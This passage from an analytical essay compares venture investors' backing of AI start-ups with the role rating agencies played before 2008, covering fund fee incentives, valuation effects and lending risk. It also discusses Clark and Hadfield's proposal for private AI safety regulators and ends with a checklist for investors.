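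Venture firms and rating agencies have different incentives. S&P earned nothing from a mortgage deal it refused to rate. A venture fund collects its 2% fee whether or not it backs SSI, so the fee gives its managers little reason to approve any particular company, but it does give them a reason to raise larger funds. Few venture funds expect to make more than ten investments per partner, because each one takes a lot of work. A firm with far more money therefore has to make bigger investments, and AI companies are among the few start-ups that can spend billions.

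Managers who want to raise another fund also need their existing investments to look good. Successful firms raise a new fund every three to five years, while they still own many of the companies in the previous fund. Clients therefore have to judge them partly by estimates of those companies' value, which rise when a company raises money at a higher price.

Barber and Yasuda (2017), in *Interim fund performance and fundraising in private equity*, found that a fund's results so far have a large effect on whether its managers can raise another. Their data covered more than 800 funds, and the link held for both venture and buyout firms, according to Buyouts' *Interim performance influences size, timing of next fund, study shows*. Firms tended to raise money when their results were at a peak. In an earlier version, Barber and Yasuda (2014) reported that firms were also reluctant to lower their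 valuations while raising money. The evidence was strongest for small, young and little-known firms, so it gives less reason to suspect the famous firms that lead the largest AI rounds.

A famous firm still benefits when a valuation rises. Menlo Ventures first backed Anthropic in 2023, when the company had no product or revenue, and has put in about $1 billion since. In June 2026, with the stake worth about $14 billion, Menlo raised $3 billion, the most in its 50-year history. *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (Dina, 2026) calls the new money "sold on a receipt". The standard 2% management fee on $3 billion would bring in $60 million a year. Andreessen Horowitz, which backed both SSI and Thinking Machines, is reportedly seeking $20 billion less than a year after unveiling more than $15 billion of funds (Didymus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz said to eye $20bn for fresh fleet of venture capital*). The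 same fee on $20 billion would be $400 million a year.

Some contracts also let managers take a share of the profit early if the estimated value of the companies they still own is high enough. *A Model of Private Equity Fund Compensation* describes this as one of the most common arrangements and finds it substantially more valuable to managers than stricter ones, largely because they are paid sooner. Managers can therefore receive cash based on a generous valuation before anyone knows whether it was right.

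But a valuation that helps a firm raise money may also be correct. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, and its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more.

There is also evidence that managers can do a good job without putting much of their own money into a fund. Robinson and Sensoy (2012), in *Do Private Equity Managers Earn Their Fees?*, studied 837 venture and buyout funds. Funds whose managers had contributed little did no worse for clients, after fees, than other funds. Managers' pay rose and shifted towards fixed fees in fundraising booms, which ought to weaken their incentives, but Robinson and Sensoy think that large, experienced clients negotiate sensible terms and that better managers can charge more. The data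 end in 2010 and come from a single large investor, so they may not describe today's much larger AI funds.

On balance, a lead investor's purchase is better evidence of sincere belief than an AAA rating was, though the investor may believe only that the next funding round will be priced higher.

### What buyers stand to gain and lose

Rating agencies used AAA to tell buyers that repayment was nearly certain, while a venture fund that buys shares promises other buyers nothing. Share buyers can still profit by following an endorser who is wrong most of the time, but bond buyers can't, because they earn much less from each success. Suppose a bond pays 0.5% a year more than a government bond for five years, and loses half its value if it fails. Someone who buys many such bonds does worse than with government bonds once about 5% of them fail. Now suppose shares in a start-up pay back ten times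 their price if it succeeds and nothing if it doesn't. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, someone who buys many of these makes money as long as fewer than 90% fail.

This advantage shrinks as share prices rise. If investors bid up the shares until success would only double their money, at least half of the companies have to succeed for the investors to break even.

Frequent failures also make it hard to tell a good endorser from a bad one. According to Metrick and Yasuda, the median venture fund expects to make 20 investments. In a fund of that size, a firm that picks a winner 10% of the time has a 61% chance of getting at least two winners, while a firm that picks one 5% of the time has a 26% chance. Two or more winners therefore raise the odds that a firm is the better of the two by a factor of only about 2.3, and it may take ten years to learn how many winners a fund has.

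A strict grade is much easier to test, in principle. If AAA bonds should fail one time in a thousand, three or more in a hundred would fail by chance less than once in 6,000 tries, provided the failures are independent. This test did not expose the mortgage ratings while house prices rose, because few of the bonds failed until many failed together. A venture firm can keep an undeserved reputation even without a favorable market.

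### Legal force and public doubt

The capital rules rewarded banks for buying AAA securities even if they distrusted the rating, but no law rewards a pension fund for buying what Sequoia buys. An investor who distrusts Sequoia can ignore it and risk only missing a good deal. Fund managers may feel pressure to join deals that their rivals are in, but that pressure is much weaker than a capital rule, and some investors resist it.

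Doubts about AI are also much more public than doubts about mortgages were. GlobalCapital argued in September 2026 that the risks "are not hidden", because thousands of commentators have pointed them out. Mortgages had a safe record before 2008, so few people gave warnings when lenders became careless. Rating agencies that misjudge AI companies therefore won't be able to claim they didn't know about the risks.

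This argument is convincing for Anthropic, whose revenue and computing commitments anyone can read about, but less so for SSI, because outsiders can debate its price but not its research. Public warnings also don't stop people from buying if they expect to sell before the trouble starts.

### When the differences shrink

The comparison is much closer when someone lends to an AI company because of its reputation. The lender's gains are limited, like those of an AAA buyer, but it has as little information as a venture investor. If a company has a 10% chance of surviving and lenders would recover nothing from a failure, they need to charge 900% interest to break even. A reputation that justifies buying the shares is therefore of little use to a lender, who needs collateral, steady income or a guarantee from a stronger company. Much of the borrowing for data centres has at least one of these.

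Some venture firms use loans or extra money from clients to join AI funding rounds quickly, Hornstein reports in *VC Firms Tap LP Pools, Warehouse Loans for Speedy AI Cash*. One firm, B Capital, was eager to invest again in Reflection AI, which makes open models, after the company's valuation more than tripled. A fund that borrows to buy shares must repay the loan even if the shares become worthless.

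Many people will own AI shares without having chosen them. A pension fund may invest through a venture firm that its members have never heard of. An index fund buys the companies in its index, usually in proportion to their market value, and nobody at the fund asks whether the price is sensible. Premise 3 is then completely true. Holding hundreds of companies gives savers some protection, but less if many of those companies depend on AI. If such companies make up 30% of an index and lose half their value together, the saver loses 15%. That is a painful loss, but far smaller than the losses on mortgage CDOs, and nobody promised the saver a safe return.

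A public share offering gives outsiders more information, since the company has to publish audited accounts and describe its risks. It also lets sceptics bet against the shares. But the banks that sell the shares resemble the rating agencies more closely than any venture firm does, because the company chooses them and they earn most of their fees only if the sale goes ahead. Early backers can eventually sell their shares too, and their names may still reassure new buyers when they no longer have any money at stake.

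### Who has drawn the comparison

The most detailed published comparisons are about rating agencies or AI regulators, not venture investors. GlobalCapital cited the rating agencies' record in urging them to resist pressure from AI companies. It warned that they will get no thanks for refusing a good rating and that everyone will blame them for granting one that proves wrong.

The guest columnist in The Information was more hopeful about the agencies, despite having met rating analysts who were still optimistic about Lucent after the telecoms bust began. The columnist compared the agencies with accountants and stock exchanges, which also take money from the companies they judge.

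A company can also use the comparison to dismiss criticism. When S&P gave tether its lowest score, Paolo Ardoino, the chief executive of tether's issuer, brought up S&P's record in the financial crisis and called the score "a badge of honor". He didn't address S&P's main reason, that risky assets had grown from 17% to 25% of tether's holdings in a year. The agencies' ratings before 2008 were too generous, which is a poor reason to ignore a harsh one.

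The most careful use of the comparison concerns AI safety. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. A government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way of meeting them. Each AI company would choose and pay its own regulator, and could switch to another.

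Clark and Hadfield's proposal looks a lot like the arrangement between banks and rating agencies, and they call the agencies "a cautionary tale" for it. They draw three lessons. Governments need the money and independence to supervise private regulators closely, which the SEC didn't do with the agencies. Governments must also protect competition, if necessary by limiting market share. And they must be able to carry out a threat to revoke a licence, which wasn't possible with the agencies because so many laws and contracts depended on their ratings.

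The lesson about competition is the least certain, because competition for mortgage business helped lower standards. Clark and Hadfield accept that regulators without strong supervision may compete by becoming more lenient. They answer that a regulator would lose its licence if it missed the government's targets, so it could compete only on cost and convenience.

That could work for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but it is much harder for a rare disaster caused by an advanced AI system. A regulator could be too lenient for years without missing a target, just as an agency could rate bonds too generously while house prices rose. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods as well as their results. Clark and Hadfield describe a promising example in medical devices, where officials from several countries watch private auditors at work. The number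 of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 to 2,711 in about 20 months, but in 2020 it was too early to know how well the audits worked. Clark and Hadfield acknowledged in a later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), that such markets won't "work in all circumstances".

The agencies' history is more relevant to this plan than to venture capital. A licensed regulator would be paid by its customers, its approval would have legal force, and it would own no shares that lose value when it makes a mistake.

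### Checks for an investor

Each part of the argument suggests something that an investor can check. The numbers match those of the premises and the conclusion.

1. Ask what the endorser saw. An investor who tested an unreleased model has learned something that others can't easily find out. One who only met the founders adds little to their public record. Then do the cheapest direct test available, such as using the product for a week or calling customers whom the company didn't suggest.
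2. Find out what the endorser gains now and what it loses later if it is wrong. Did it already own shares before this round? Is it raising a new fund, or selling chips to the company? A large purchase by a new investor with no other business there is better evidence than a higher price set by existing shareholders.
3. Count the checks that investors made, not the investors, because some funds may have copied others. A fund that looked and declined may be worth a phone call as well.
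4. Match the weight of the endorsement to the possible loss. A share buyer can work out what chance of success the price requires, write down a result that should appear within a year or two if the company is on track, and keep the stake small enough to lose. A lender should ask who will repay the debt if the technology fails, and turn down the loan if the only answer is the founder's reputation.
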